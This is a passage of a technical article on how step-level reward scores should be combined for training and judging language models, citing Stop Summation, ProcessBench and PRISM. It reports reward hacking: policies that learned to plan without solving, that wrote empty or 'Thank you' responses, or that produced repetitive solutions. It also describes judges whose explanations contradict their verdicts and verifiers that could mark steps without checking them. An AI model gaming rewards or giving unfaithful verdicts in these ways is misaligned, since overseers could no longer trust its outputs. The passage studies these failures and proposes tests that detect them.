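The choice of rule matters more once a policy is trained on it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on step scores with two rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their alternative approximates the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/0.1), which puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. With scores of 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, the sum is 2.5 and the minimum is −0.5, so only the sum gives the solution a positive reward.

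With the sum, the policy learned to plan without solving anything, because steps that planned the solution tended to score higher than steps that carried it out. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the best version, although the five scores they list average 48.3%.

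The minimum eventually failed too. Around step 270, the policy began to write empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The scorer reads from left to right and couldn't detect that nothing would follow. The rule also has a gap. It sets a global condition, that every step must be correct, but a response with no steps meets that condition without containing a solution.

Adding a reward for the correct final answer on a tenth of the problems delayed this and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. In another run with doubled step scores, training still collapsed at step 365, after the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer.

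These experiments involved a global requirement, since one wrong step can spoil a solution. They are good evidence that a sum is the wrong rule for such tasks, but they provide little information about tasks where the goal is a total.

### Letting the judge work first

A judge that writes before it scores can check one step at a time and keep a running count, so it doesn't have to compute the total in a single pass. If it can also run code, it can use a short program to add 50 numbers or count the letter u exactly. The program only adds what the judge gives it, though, so the judge must still decide which sentences contain an error.

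On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9, against 61.9 for GPT-4o. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, against 61.2 for the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The test is well suited to this question because a judge has to check every step to confirm that a solution has no errors. But the models in each pair differ in training as well as in how much they write. The best step scorer reached 78.3 without writing anything, and QwQ accepted only 54.6% of the fully correct solutions to olympiad problems.

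Counting over long documents remains harder, and extra reasoning gave only limited help on the Oolong benchmark described earlier.

The score may also not depend on the written reasoning. A judge may form a preference from the style of a response and then write a justification for it. Tang and colleagues found explanations that contradicted the verdict. A tester can check whether the score depends on the reasoning by changing only one mark in it and seeing whether the score changes.

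A formula can make the connection certain. In *PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing between solutions, a verifier marks each step as +1, 0 or −1 and then judges the final answer. A program computes

score = a + b × (a measure of how clean the steps are),

where a and b depend on the verdict about the final answer. A solution with a correct answer gets at least 0.5, and one with an incorrect answer stays below 0.3. The step marks therefore affect the ranking only among solutions with the same verdict, so a flawed proof of a true statement still beats a nearly perfect attempt that ends in a slip.

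The formula guarantees that the score depends on the marks, but a verifier could still assign those marks without checking the steps. For example, it could write +1 beside every line of a polished solution. Planting an error in one step at a time and recording whether that step's mark changes would show which steps the verifier had checked.
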